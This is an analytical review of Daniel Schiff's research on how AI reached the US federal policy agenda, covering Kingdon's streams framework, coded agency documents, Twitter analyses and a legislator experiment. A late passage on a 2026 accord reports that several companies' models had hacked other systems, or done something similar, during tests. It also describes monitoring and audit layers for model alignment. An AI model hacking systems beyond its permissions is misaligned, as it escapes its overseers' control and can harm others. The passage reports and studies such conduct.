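# Daniel Schiff on agenda-setting and policy windows in US AI policy

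## Kingdon's theory of policy agendas and Schiff's question about AI

Agenda-setting is the process through which some issues, and some ways of defining them, get serious attention from policymakers. Governments can attend to only a few problems at a time, so much of politics happens before any vote, as people compete over which conditions count as problems, what sort of problem each one is, and which remedies deserve consideration. Artificial intelligence went through this stage in the United States in the second half of the 2010s. Federal agencies wrote strategies, research plans and statements of principle, while Congress regulated little. Those documents could present AI as a source of growth, a contest with China, or a cause of discrimination and lost privacy, and each description suggested different laws.

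Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University, studies which of these descriptions took hold. He co-directs Purdue's Governance and Responsible AI Lab. According to the university's *Daniel Schiff* page, he came to public policy from philosophy. His Georgia Tech dissertation, *Setting the Agenda for AI* (2022), used documents, social media messages and an experiment on state legislators. A version of one part became his main paper on the subject, *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (2023).

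Schiff asks whether the federal AI agenda followed the older pattern of technology policy, in which experts pursue economic and strategic gain, or a newer one that puts social goals first and gives the public a say. To answer this, he uses John Kingdon's account of what an agenda consists of.

### The Multiple Streams Framework

Kingdon, an American political scientist, interviewed people in and around the federal government about health and transport policy in the late 1970s and published the results in 1984 as *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He started from the "garbage can" model of organisations, developed by Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen. In their model, organisations with vague goals and shifting membership rarely identify a problem and then search for a solution. Problems, solutions, participants and occasions for making decisions arise separately, and the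 outcome depends on which of them come together. People often have a solution first and then look for a problem it might solve.

Kingdon reworked this into three streams. He kept problems and solutions, and combined participants and occasions for choice into a stream of politics, as Signé (2026) explains in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*. His Multiple Streams Framework holds that an issue reaches the agenda when someone joins the three streams. The framework applies best under ambiguity, which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, define as a situation with more than one way of thinking about the same problem. AI policy fits that definition very well.

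The problem stream concerns how a bad condition that people have put up with becomes a problem they believe government should address. Kingdon described three things that bring about this change. An indicator is a measure that reveals the size of a condition or a shift in it. A focusing event draws attention to a problem. Feedback is what officials learn from existing programmes through complaints, audits and cost overruns. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and "Windows" of Opportunity* gives rising deaths from opioid addiction as an indicator and Hurricane Katrina as a focusing event, after which Congress let the federal emergency agency move supplies before a storm instead of waiting for other governments to ask.

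Thomas Birkland, whose work Signé summarises, found that the effect of a focusing event depends on whether the public already cares about the policy area, whether the causes and harms are clear, and whether organised groups are ready to use the event.

In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals, usually out of public view. Kingdon compared the process to natural selection in a "policy primeval soup". In the extracts in the University of Utah's *Garbage Can As a Model of Policy Making*, he describes researchers, congressional staff and analysts trying out ideas over lunch, in papers and at hearings, then amending them and trying again. He called this long process "softening up". New proposals come more from recombining old elements than from sudden invention. Two of the tests that decide which ones survive matter a great deal for Schiff:

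- Technical feasibility: whether specialists believe that a proposal could be put into practice and would do what its supporters want from it.
- Value acceptability: whether a proposal fits what specialists and policymakers think government should be doing in the first place.

A proposal's chances also depend on its cost and on whether the public and elected officials are expected to tolerate it. A heavy tax on automation, for example, might be easy enough to administer but still fail to win support in Washington.

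The politics stream includes the national mood, interest group activity, and the make-up of the current government. Kingdon treated the streams as largely independent because elections happen on schedule whether or not anyone has a good proposal ready, and specialists keep refining proposals that no politician has asked for.

A policy window is a limited period in which the three streams can be joined and a proposal can advance. A pressing problem may open one, as may a political change such as a new administration. The window closes when attention moves on, sympathetic officials leave, people feel they have dealt with the matter, or nobody has a workable proposal. Preparation matters so much because few people can design a credible policy in the weeks that a window stays open. The streams are joined by a policy entrepreneur, someone inside or outside government who invests time, energy and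 resources in attaching a proposal to a problem and winning political support for it.

One of Kingdon's own cases, the health maintenance organization (HMO), includes every element of his theory. An HMO charges each member a fixed sum and provides whatever care the member needs, so it gains by keeping people well. At the time, American doctors and hospitals usually charged for each service. By 1970 the cost of Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes that Congress had created five years earlier, was rising fast. The rising cost was both an indicator and feedback in Kingdon's terms, and the Nixon administration wanted its own response. Early that year Paul Ellwood, a Minnesota physician, met federal health officials and proposed the HMO.

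Ellwood had been developing the ideas behind the HMO for a long time without knowing what they were for. In his oral history, *In First Person* (2011), he recalls running a polio hospital in Minneapolis that lost its patients when the Salk vaccine arrived in 1955. The staff turned it into a rehabilitation hospital, but as they got better at the work, they sent people home sooner and the hospital began to lose money. Ellwood thought of filling the beds with children who had learning disorders. Then, on evening rounds, he found a ward of them crying and concluded that the incentives of the business were leading him to harm them. Through the 1960s he read about management and incentives and developed a theory of reform. He had also known since his boyhood in Oakland about the prepaid health plan for Henry Kaiser's wartime shipyard workers. The HMO combined these existing ideas, as one would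 expect from Kingdon's theory.

HMOs also passed the tests. Kaiser's plan showed that they were technically feasible. They met the test of value acceptability because supporters could present them to a Republican administration as private competition. According to *HMOs Competition and Government* (1975), supporters argued that competition from HMOs would make fee-for-service medicine more efficient and hold down costs for everyone. Nixon endorsed the idea in 1971, and later that year his health department called for 1,700 HMOs by 1980. Congress passed an HMO Act in 1973.

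Lawrence Brown, in a Brookings book on the federal HMO effort, examined a decade in which three presidents and five Congresses worked on the policy with very modest results. Kingdon's theory explains how a proposal gets serious attention, and later scholars have had to add further stages to explain adoption and what follows it. Similarly, evidence that an AI issue reached the federal agenda does not show that anybody did much about it.

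### Two paradigms and their rival predictions

Kingdon's framework directs researchers to events, indicators, problems, proposals and the people who push them. It doesn't specify what these will be about, so Schiff also drew on a second body of writing, on paradigms of technology policy. A paradigm here is a shared set of goals and the understanding of the problem, choice of instruments and vocabulary that go with them.

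In the traditional paradigm, technology policy pursues economic and strategic gain, centres on firms and is led by experts. Its usual instruments are research funding, scientific and technical education, support for regional clusters of firms, and controls on exports and investment. The transformative paradigm grew partly out of disappointment with this approach, which had done little about inequality or climate change. Its supporters want technology policy to pursue social goals and to involve citizens and civil society groups along with companies and scientists. They accept that innovation can do harm and may require precaution.

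From the two paradigms Schiff derived opposed predictions about what federal AI documents would contain. He calls them provisional, "rough hypotheses".

| Part of the agenda | Traditional paradigm | Transformative paradigm |
|---|---|---|
| Focusing events and indicators | Concern economic strategy and rivalry between nations; mean more to experts than to the public | Concern social and ethical harm; easy to grasp and close to public worries |
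| Problems, solutions and issue frames | Centre on growth and national strength, through research and technical education; assume that innovation is good | Centre on inequality and vulnerable groups; treat innovation with more suspicion |
| Experts and the public | Experts do most of the shaping; documents ask for more expertise | The public does much of the shaping; documents ask for wider participation |

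Schiff argues that AI is a demanding test of whether technology policy is changing. Governments, companies and academics had all called for public participation in AI policy, and ethical criticism of AI was widespread. If the transformative paradigm could not take over in AI policy, it would be unlikely to do so for a less controversial technology. However, while a failure in such favourable conditions would reveal a lot about technology policy in general, a success might only reflect how unusual AI is.

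The material also doesn't fit neatly into the table's columns. An agency may want AI to be trustworthy because untrustworthy systems injure people, or because the public won't buy them. Schiff uses the label "hybrid" for problems and solutions that can serve either paradigm, such as trust and transparency, and the results depend a good deal on how many items get that label.

The first row depends on the definition of "focusing event". Birkland reserves the term for events that are sudden, fairly rare, usually harmful and confined to a particular place. Schiff uses it broadly to include technical advances, military developments and a program's victory at the board game Go, because these were the events that officials writing about AI mentioned. But the broad definition favours the traditional side of the comparison. Birkland's definition would exclude the Go victory, which harmed nobody, but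 would still include a fatal crash of a self-driving car.

### Innovation, competition and ethics

An issue frame presents an issue by stressing some aspects and leaving out others. Frames influence which solutions look natural. They also influence who gets listened to, so the second and third rows of the table are connected. If AI is presented as a matter of military strength, defence specialists are the obvious people to ask. But if the issue is faulty automated decisions about welfare benefits, the people who lost their benefits know something that those specialists don't.

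Schiff tracks three frames, which he defines most fully in a later paper, *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024). The innovation frame presents AI as a source of economic growth and productivity, and its advocates tend to ask for research money and a larger technical workforce. The ethics frame focuses on AI's social and ethical effects, such as bias, loss of privacy and inequality, and its advocates are more likely to favour strict regulation. The competition frame presents AI as a contest between nations, chiefly the United States and China. Schiff calls this the geopolitics frame in his 2023 paper. In 2020 the Future of Defense Task Force, a group of US House members, described losing that contest as a serious threat to the economy and national security.

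"Competitiveness", a favourite word in Washington, covers two of these frames. It can mean a productive economy or staying ahead of China, and politicians easily switch between the two meanings. The Senate put both ideas in the title of a 2021 bill, the United States Innovation and Competition Act. But the arguments differ, because American growth is good under the innovation frame even if China grows just as fast, while only the lead matters under the competition frame. The two goals can conflict, as with export controls on computer chips, which may protect the lead while costing American firms sales.

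Both frames belong to the traditional paradigm, so a finding that the agenda is "traditional" doesn't show which argument mattered more. This is one reason Schiff counted them separately. Across the 63 federal documents in the 2023 paper, growth is the leading theme far more often than rivalry. Schiff also points out that an "AI safety" frame, separate from these three, has become more popular in recent years.

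### Reading an agenda from documents

The 2023 paper takes its title from the policy window, but Schiff's method could not detect one. He searched texts, mostly from the executive branch, for a subset of Kingdon's elements. Government reports contain evidence of events, indicators, problems, solutions and frames, but usually little of windows or entrepreneurs. The lobbying, private meetings and congressional hearings in which someone might join the streams appear only where an agency happened to mention them. Schiff acknowledges this and lists weak entrepreneurship and a failure to join the streams among the explanations he could not examine. His statement that the window for AI policy "is not yet closed" is a judgement about the period rather than a measured result.

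Selective use of the framework is common. DeLeo and colleagues report that critics have faulted many applications for failing to define and measure its concepts consistently. Schiff does better than most because he published his categories and counted them. Another criticism applies to him more directly. According to *The garbage can model*, a handbook chapter on the theory behind Kingdon's, that theory is better at explaining when an agenda changes than how or why. Schiff pooled five years of documents and studied their content rather than the timing of changes. His results therefore provide little evidence about whether Kingdon was right, though they help in comparing the two paradigms.

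In the HMO case, the health department's 1971 paper presented rising costs as the problem and prepaid plans as the solution, in that order. A reader could not have learned from this that the idea began years earlier in a half-empty hospital in Minneapolis, or that its author had to wait for an administration that had a use for it. Similarly, when a federal document on AI mentions biased algorithms and then proposes a technical standard, the standard may have been a response to the bias, or someone may already have had the idea.

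## What federal AI documents treated as problems and solutions

The documents in the 2023 paper came from AI.gov, the federal government's AI website, where White House staff had posted a list of "key strategic documents". Schiff took the 66 items dated between January 2016 and December 2020 and dropped a duplicate and two that hardly discussed AI. The remaining 63 included strategies, budget papers, technical reports, ethical principles, requests for public comment and some international agreements. Agencies wrote many of them in response to executive orders. Using the government's own list meant that officials rather than Schiff decided what belonged to the federal AI agenda, but it also limited the study to what officials were willing to display.

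Schiff read about 2,300 pages and coded more than 4,100 paragraphs, marking every codebook item that applied to each. For example, a paragraph with a warning that America would lose its lead over China because of a shortage of engineers, and a call for scholarships, would get one code for the problem, one for the solution and one for the competition frame. He started with categories from earlier research and revised them heavily as he went. He kept only the 16 problems that averaged more than one mention per document, and sorted them and 16 solutions by the two paradigms of technology policy.

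| | Traditional | Hybrid | Transformative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focusing events | Expert concerns; games; geopolitics and military; adoption by industry and government; technical advances | (none) | Protests; scandals and disasters |
| Indicators | Economy and workforce; education; expert concerns; geopolitics and military; technical performance | (none) | Poverty, harm and fairness; scandals and disasters |
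| Problems | Realising benefits; workforce and education; performance and reliability; security and military; data quality and access; misuse and hostile actors | Accountability; privacy; safety; transparency; trust | Fairness and bias; human and civil rights; inequality and inclusion; value alignment; vulnerable populations |
| Solutions | Cooperation and dialogue; research and adoption; data quality and access; workforce and education; pilot projects | Building trust; diverse participation; grants and procurement; human–AI teaming; impact and risk assessment; monitoring and reporting; standards; transparency | Public engagement; social and ethical consideration; technical fixes for ethics |

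Schiff gave each document equal weight because the documents varied so much in length that a simple total of mentions could mislead. For example, one long report might contain 100 mentions of problems, 90 about privacy and 10 about the workforce, while two short strategies contain 10 mentions each, with one about privacy and nine about the workforce. Privacy would then account for 92 of the 120 mentions, or 77%, even though its share was only 10% in two of the three documents. With equal weighting, its share would be the average of 90%, 10% and 10%, or about 37%. The drawback is that a document with one mention counts as much as a document with a hundred. Schiff found that weighted and unweighted figures gave much the same results.

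### What the counts show

Nearly 96% of the focusing events in the documents were traditional, as were 84% of the indicators. Forty documents included at least one traditional event, but only ten included a protest, scandal or disaster. Thirty-one included at least one traditional indicator, and 13 included one of another kind. The documents contained very little of what the press had reported about biased facial recognition, wrongful arrests, self-driving car crashes and hiring software that discriminated against women.

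Agencies offered little evidence for the problems they named. Schiff counted 4,689 mentions of problems, against 274 of events and 294 of indicators, so officials mentioned problems about eight times as often as events and indicators combined. In Kingdon's theory, such evidence helps turn a condition into a problem. Either the problems had been established elsewhere before drafting began, or the agencies felt no need to argue that they existed.

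Almost all of the 63 documents used the ethics frame, but fewer than one in five made it their main theme. The innovation frame appeared in 59 documents, the ethics frame in 57 and the competition frame in 37. All three appeared together in 36. Schiff found that innovation was the most frequently used frame in 40 documents, ethics in 12 and competition in four, which leaves seven with no single leading frame.

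This second count also has a weakness, because it treats a frame as dominant if it appears more often than each of the others, by any margin. A document with ten paragraphs on growth and nine on ethics counts for innovation just as much as one with fifty on growth and one on ethics. Some of the 40 documents could therefore be fairly evenly split.

The problem that officials mentioned most was the need to realise AI's benefits. The harm in this case is a future one, the growth or better services that the country would miss by moving too slowly. The four leading problems accounted for 44% of all mentions. The five transformative problems together had about 16%, roughly half the share they would have had if mentions were spread evenly over the 16 categories.

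Here too, an issue could appear in many documents without getting much attention in any of them. Fairness and bias came up in 41 documents, inequality or inclusion in 28, and human or civil rights in 25. These counts are not so far from the 49 for workforce and education. Schiff suggests that agencies often just named ethical problems in a long list.

Solutions were more concentrated than problems. Four kinds made up 53% of the total: cooperation, mostly between government and industry; research and wider adoption; better access to data; and a larger technical workforce. Some followed directly from a stated problem. For example, an agency complained of too few skilled workers and asked for training. The next group were hybrids such as impact assessments, standards and reporting requirements, whose effect would depend on what the assessors had to look for. Proposals to strengthen the social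 safety net or redistribute income through taxes were so rare that Schiff left them out of the analysis.

The gap between general statements and specific proposals was widest on public participation. In 2020 the White House budget office told agencies planning AI regulation to give the public ample chance to take part, and made this the second principle in its guidance. The public appeared in 46 documents across the collection, not many fewer than the 57 in which experts appeared. But only 24 contained a proposal for public engagement, and only 13 referred to public opinion as something worth knowing.

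The agencies mostly wrote about serving the public, educating it and winning its trust, with information flowing one way. Sometimes "the public" meant companies that might comment on a proposed rule. When officials wanted experts, by contrast, they often specified which ones, in what role and by what date. Schiff linked groups to solutions by checking whether both appeared in the same paragraph. He calls this a rough measure and thinks that, if anything, it exaggerates the public's part.

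### Ethics in the service of adoption

Schiff thinks ethics underwent "subsumption" in these documents, by which he means that officials treated ethical concerns as a means to some other goal, usually growth or the spread of AI, and not as important in themselves. In a 2020 report on explainable AI, for instance, the Commerce Department warned that suspicions of bias "may slow societal acceptance and adoption of the technology".

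A biased system harms the people it misjudges even if no one suspects the bias, but the Commerce Department's sentence is about the damage that suspicion does to the technology. The distinction affects policy because an agency worried about injured people has to find and correct the bias, while one worried about slow adoption might do that or might settle for explanations that reassure users. The Department of Homeland Security reasoned similarly when it recommended building public trust partly to protect its own reputation.

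Agencies featured ethics prominently in introductions and mission statements but said less about it in the detailed sections on what they would do. They also placed it low on lists of priorities. Officials tended to describe ethical questions as things to understand better, while they had definite plans for research and training.

Some of the clearest exceptions came from defence and intelligence, where one would expect the traditional paradigm to be strongest. The Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence were unusually active on ethics in 2020. A year earlier, the Air Force had written that AI "is not the solution to every problem" and that its use had to respect the service's ethical, moral and legal obligations. This is close to the precaution in the transformative paradigm. Among civilian agencies, Schiff credits the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration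 with combining innovation with safety, privacy and access for people who might otherwise lack transport.

He is also unsure whether subsumption is bad. Privacy might start as a moral demand and end up as a routine step in software development. The engineers' manual might never mention dignity or rights, yet people's data could be safer than before. A researcher who looks for ethical language would record this as a loss. Researchers would need to find out what agencies did after publishing the documents to tell whether a concern had lost its substance or been put into practice. The 2023 paper examines only the documents themselves.

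Schiff's claim about subsumption also has the least quantitative support of any part of his argument. He supports it with quotations and his reading of where ethics appeared, but he doesn't report how many of the ethical passages treated ethics as a means and how many as an end.

### How far the results depend on the coding

The 96% figure for traditional events is the paper's most striking number but probably its least informative, because five of the seven event categories are traditional and they are very broad. Schiff cites a typical example from 2019, when the Office of the Director of National Intelligence wrote that AI had made dramatic advances in vision, language and game playing. Many government reports on AI open with a similar sentence, and each one adds to the traditional total. Birkland's narrower definition would exclude most such entries, and the percentage could be very different.

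Only ten documents mentioned a protest, scandal or disaster. This count is much more reliable than the count of technical advances because it doesn't depend on how one defines a technical advance.

Schiff also classified expert warnings as traditional, because his framework treats reliance on experts as a mark of the traditional paradigm. This merges who is speaking with what they are worried about. It is an odd fit for Stephen Hawking's and Elon Musk's warnings that AI might endanger humanity, which were not about economic strategy. The choice made little difference for 2016 to 2020, because he found hardly any trace of these warnings in the documents. In a period when officials did cite them, growing alarm about AI would count as evidence of traditional policy.

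The hybrid category matters more. The four leading problems had 44% of mentions and the transformative ones 16%, so the remaining 40% belonged to the five hybrids and two other traditional problems. Privacy and safety are hybrids, although many people would call them ethical concerns. Someone who counted all five hybrids as ethical would get a considerably higher figure than 16%. Schiff did not, because he judged that agencies rarely discussed privacy or safety in terms of what happens to people. He may well be right, but the result for problems depends heavily on his own judgement of the passages. The result for solutions depends on it even more, since half of the solution categories are hybrids.

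Schiff did all the coding himself. Studies of this kind often have two people code the same texts separately and report how often they agree, but the 2023 paper has no such figure. He did recode some documents from scratch to check his consistency, ask specialists to comment on the codebook, and publish it. A second reader would almost certainly agree with him about whether a document mentions the workforce. It is harder to judge whether a paragraph on trust is about citizens or customers, and the argument for subsumption relies on judgments of that kind.

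The choice of documents also limits the findings. Schiff defends his focus on the executive branch by arguing that agencies write more neutrally than legislators and in enough detail to analyse. He concedes that scandals may have influenced the public or members of Congress while agencies habitually left them out of official reports. Donald Trump was also president for about four of the five years studied, and because the paper pools the whole period, its results can't separate a lasting American approach to technology from the preferences of one administration.

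Other research partly supports Schiff's findings. He cites work by Inga Ulnicane and colleagues on international AI policy, and by Köstler and Ossewaarde on German politics and media, where growth, rivalry and ethics were also prominent. He bases his account of the growth frame on *Contending Frames* (2021), a study of AI rhetoric by Imbrie and colleagues at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. These works make it less likely that he invented the categories, but they don't check the proportions he reports. The closest match is Tero Erkkilä's analysis of global AI rankings, which, according to Schiff, also found that the indicators overwhelmingly measure things like research output and skills.

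The firmest findings are that the documents rarely mentioned scandals, that agencies mentioned ethics nearly everywhere but seldom made it the main theme, and that few documents proposed a way for the public to take part. The exact split between traditional and transformative is much less certain.

### Federal AI documents since 2020

Anyone repeating the study now would have far more material. AGORA, an archive that Schiff helped to build, holds over 1,000 AI laws and policies, according to ETO's *AI innovation and security executive order, Ghana's National AI Strategy, state docs* (2026). *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that scores policies on five goals, including national security and civil rights. Its categories differ from Schiff's, so its scores can't extend his figures. A few prominent documents can still show which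 themes officials have put first.

The first of eight principles in President Biden's 2023 order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), was that AI must be safe and secure. Trump repealed the order on returning to office in January 2025. His replacement order aimed "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", as quoted in R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025). It put rivalry first, as only four of Schiff's 63 documents had done.

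The AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, contained more than 90 actions on innovation, infrastructure and international diplomacy, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group. Most would fit the traditional paradigm, but the summary in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* also lists research on interpretability (working out how AI models reach their outputs), evaluations of models, and biosecurity.

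Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work, had too few mentions in Schiff's documents to meet his threshold of 63. Risks from advanced AI rank much higher on the policy agenda today. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that leading companies agreed in August 2026 to a voluntary arrangement that lets the government review their most capable models, but that officials kept its terms private.

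On September 29 Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control: monitoring of models by the company, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a board committee. The monitoring should cover alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) as well as cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and companies should stop their models from hacking other systems. Several signatories had recently disclosed that their models had done this or something similar during tests. Harmful incidents, which rarely appeared in the earlier documents, had helped to produce the accord.

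The Accord creates no legal duties. Tom Wheeler objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that it lets the companies define their own oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said at the signing, "Safety is how trust is earned." The Commerce Department might have given the same reason for safety in 2020.

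## Whether economic and ethical arguments drew legislators' attention

Schiff's 63 documents came mostly from federal agencies, so they contain little evidence about what interested elected politicians. For his 2024 paper, he studied politicians by comparing tweets about AI from members of Congress and the public. In 2021, he and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, who co-directs the Purdue lab with him, emailed the country's state legislators to see which arguments about AI they would respond to.

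### Tweets about AI, 2017 to 2019

Schiff collected 4.9 million public tweets tagged #AI and the tweets of nearly everyone who served in Congress during those three years. Members of Congress sent about 1.1 million tweets, but only 1,477 were about AI, and more than half of the members who tweeted never mentioned it. He also collected 5,773 *New York Times* articles that mentioned artificial intelligence, mainly to represent the national mood in Kingdon's politics stream.

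Schiff used lists of keywords to sort these messages into frames. "Growth", "invest" or "potential" put a message in the innovation frame, "bias", "privacy" or "safe" in the ethics frame, and "China", "military" or "ahead" in the competition frame. One keyword was enough, and a message could belong to several frames. To check the lists, Schiff classified 1,000 public and 1,000 congressional messages by hand. The frames the lists assigned were nearly always right, but the lists missed 30% of the public's ethics messages, compared with 5% of its innovation messages.

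In Congress, the share of messages about AI that used an ethics frame rose from almost zero in early 2017 to about half by the end of 2019, overtaking the innovation frame. The share that used a competition frame rose from almost zero to about a quarter. Among the hashtag users, the ethics share grew only from 5 or 6% to 8%.

These results differ greatly from those for the agency documents, fewer than one in five of which made ethics their main theme. Some of the difference is probably real, since politicians can respond to a scandal the same day, while agencies seldom respond to scandals in their reports. But Schiff also measured ethics differently. In the 2023 paper he counted safety and trust as hybrids, whereas here "safe", "trust", "threat" and "fear" are all ethics keywords. A tweet praising self-driving cars for making roads safer therefore counts as ethics, and one that calls Chinese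 AI a threat counts as both ethics and competition. Congress as a whole also sent only about nine AI tweets in an average week, so a few keen members could move the percentages a lot.

### Whether Congress followed the public

Because interest in AI was growing everywhere in these years, any two counts of AI messages would have risen together, even if neither group read the other's messages. Schiff therefore compared week-to-week changes instead of totals, using a type of model called ARIMA, which also accounts for the way an unusual week can carry over into the next. This comparison tests whether congressional messages jumped in the same weeks as public messages.

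Economic and ethical arguments did draw legislators' attention. Schiff reports that Congress averaged 6.66 tweets about AI a week. His model predicts 1.49 more, a rise of 22.4%, in a week when public messages were one standard deviation higher (roughly, a typical-sized jump). He repeated the calculation for each frame and also used Congress's messages to predict the public's.

| Messages counted | Extra congressional tweets that week | Rise over average | p-value | p-value with Congress predicting the public |
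|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI messages | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Innovation frame | 0.46 | 20.2% | 0.015 | 0.042 |
| Ethics frame | 0.26 | 13.1% | 0.149 | 0.161 |
| Competition frame | 0.03 | 3.7% | 0.733 | 0.694 |

The p-value is the probability of getting an association at least this strong if there were no real one. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

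The average of 6.66 tweets a week is puzzling, because 1,477 tweets over 156 weeks is about 9.4 a week. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Using the higher average, the overall rise would be about 16%.

Schiff concludes that the public leads Congress on AI, but the p-values are nearly the same in both directions, as one would expect from a test of whether two things happen in the same week. He argues that the influence was mostly one-way because a jump in public messages went with 22.4% more congressional ones, while a jump in congressional messages went with only 2.4% more public ones.

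I don't think the percentages can bear that weight, because they depend on how much each group's output normally varies.

Suppose that Congress's count typically moves by 6 tweets around its average of 6.66, that the public's moves by 3,000 around its average of 31,322, and that the correlation between them is 0.25. A typical jump in either count then predicts a quarter of a typical jump in the other. That is 1.5 tweets for Congress, or 23% of its average, and 750 tweets for the public, or 2.4% of its average. These percentages are almost identical to Schiff's, although nothing in the invented figures makes either group the leader.

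His second model, a vector autoregression, is better suited to testing who moved first. It uses messages from the public, Congress and the *Times* over the previous two weeks to predict what each will publish next. Public messages accounted for 9 to 10% of the variation in Congress's AI messages, and the *Times* for 4 to 5%. Congress had no detectable effect on the public. The link again appeared for messages about AI in general and about innovation, but not for those about ethics or competition.

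This adds some evidence that the public moved first, but the evidence is weaker than it seems. When two groups' messages increase in the same week, the standard procedure attributes the shared increase to whichever group the researcher lists first, and Schiff doesn't report his order. When he used only earlier weeks' messages in the simpler model, the effects shrank and lost significance. Most of the association is therefore between messages sent in the same week, which makes it hard to tell who followed whom.

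Outside events could also produce it. The White House's launch of the American AI Initiative in February 2019, for example, gave both hashtag users and members of Congress something new to post about. Schiff acknowledges the problem but thinks few influences would reach either group except through the media or each other. He also argues from the apparent one-way pattern that outside events matter little, but that pattern is doubtful for the reasons above.

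### Whether only economic messages mattered

Schiff's most striking claim is that public discussion of AI influences Congress only when it concerns the economic side. He bases this on a statistically significant result for innovation and a non-significant one for ethics. But the two results may not differ significantly from each other, and he doesn't test the difference directly in the paper or its appendices.

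The p-values imply 95% ranges of roughly 0.1 to 0.8 extra tweets for innovation and −0.1 to 0.6 for ethics, which mostly overlap. If the two estimates are independent and the true effects are equal, a gap as large as the observed one would occur by chance about four times in ten. The competition estimate is much smaller, but it is also compatible with a rise of a fifth or more, because Congress sent so few messages of that kind.

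The best evidence for a real difference between innovation and ethics comes from an appendix in which Schiff follows individual members instead of Congress as a whole. Among the 42 members who tweeted about AI at least ten times, the gap is about twice its standard error, which is just about enough for statistical significance. However, the paper translates the overall result for these 42 members into 5.45 extra tweets a week, while it links the same jump among the public to only 1.10 extra tweets from all of Congress. Both figures could be right only if the other members cut their tweeting sharply, so the units may be wrong.

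The method also makes it harder to detect any influence on Congress's attention to ethics. The largest change in the data is the slow growth of that attention over three years, which comparing week-to-week changes removes. If years of criticism gradually persuaded members to talk about bias, this test would miss the effect. The keyword lists missed 30% of the public's ethics messages, which could also hide a link if the share missed varied from week to week.

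It isn't clear that economic and ethical arguments differed in how much attention they drew from legislators. Schiff notes that the ethics estimates are fairly large and that some come close to significance. He suggests that the apparent difference may arise because politicians hear only what they already want to hear, or because the public cares more about innovation than about ethics.

### Who the hashtag users were

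Schiff expects people who post with #AI to be younger, better educated, more urban and more often male than the US population, and probably more liberal. He defends using their posts by arguing that such people are also more likely to vote, attend hearings and contact their representatives. Companies advertising AI products can also use the hashtag, and the paper describes no step to exclude them or people outside the United States.

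This matters for a comparison with *Who Leads?* (2019), in which Barberá, Casas and colleagues studied 46 political issues, not including AI, in the Congress of 2013–14. They treated a random sample of American Twitter users, people who followed major news outlets, and supporters of each party as separate groups. They used daily data, including messages from the previous seven days, to see who took up an issue first.

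Barberá and his co-authors found that Congress followed the public more than it led, but mostly followed party supporters. When Democratic supporters raised the share of their messages about an issue by ten percentage points, the model predicted a total of about 3 extra points of attention from Democrats in Congress over 15 days. The same rise among randomly chosen users predicted about 2 points, and such users rarely shifted their attention that far. The researchers call these results descriptive rather than causal, since unobserved factors could affect several groups.

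Schiff's findings may well agree with theirs, although he presents them as contradicting their results on the general public. Anyone who posts about AI under a hashtag has already taken an interest in a technical subject, so Schiff's sample is more like their attentive users than their random sample. They found that Congress did respond to attentive users.

State politics seems to work similarly. CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025) reports that state legislators respond to both constituents and national politicians, and that politically engaged partisans have more influence than other constituents.

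### An experiment with state legislators

An experiment that assigns messages at random avoids the problem of outside events. A scandal or a new law affects every group alike, so any difference in response beyond chance comes from the messages.

In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to email about 7,300 state legislative offices. Each email contained a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or only background on the think tank, and each of these came in an economic and an ethical form, making six versions. One of the ethical stories was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested after a faulty facial recognition match. An economic one described growing competition between the United States and China. All the emails invited legislators to a webinar on AI that December, and the researchers recorded who clicked on the links, who registered and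 who attended.

In the experiment reported in *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, stories raised engagement by 34% over the background email, and expert information raised it by 28%. The economic and ethical versions did equally well, and Schiff and Schiff report that this held regardless of party. They had registered their plan in advance, which made it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

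The increases are relative, so their practical size depends on how many offices responded to the background email. If 5% did, a 34% increase would bring the figure to 6.7%; if 20% did, it would be almost 27%. At the 5% rate, with three equal groups of about 2,400 offices, stories would have drawn responses from only about seven more offices than expert information, a gap that could easily be chance. The lack of a detectable difference between the economic and ethical versions makes a large advantage for economic arguments unlikely, unless very few offices responded at all. Chance could still have hidden a small difference between them.

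The background email used for comparison linked to the think tank's website, whereas the others offered a story or fact sheet about AI. Some legislators may have clicked simply because there was something relevant to read. This would help explain why stories and facts did about equally well, and it would mean that the 34% does not purely measure the effect of storytelling.

The economic version also combined two of Schiff's frames, since its material covered both economic and geopolitical implications, and the story about China belongs to the competition frame. The experiment therefore can't show whether appealing to growth works better than appealing to rivalry, though the Twitter study treats the two frames separately.

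Legislators engaged more when their legislature had more staff and resources, and when their state had not yet passed AI laws. The researchers could not assign these characteristics at random, so other differences between states may explain the pattern. It still creates a difficulty for policy entrepreneurs, because legislators new to AI policy are the most receptive, but legislatures with the fewest sources of information are the hardest to reach.

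### Attention and support

Clicking on a link takes a legislator almost no effort, and an aide may do it instead. Kingdon's "softening up" requires this kind of early attention, but a proposal can attract attention without winning support. In *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found that stories could even reduce state legislators' support for early childcare policies.

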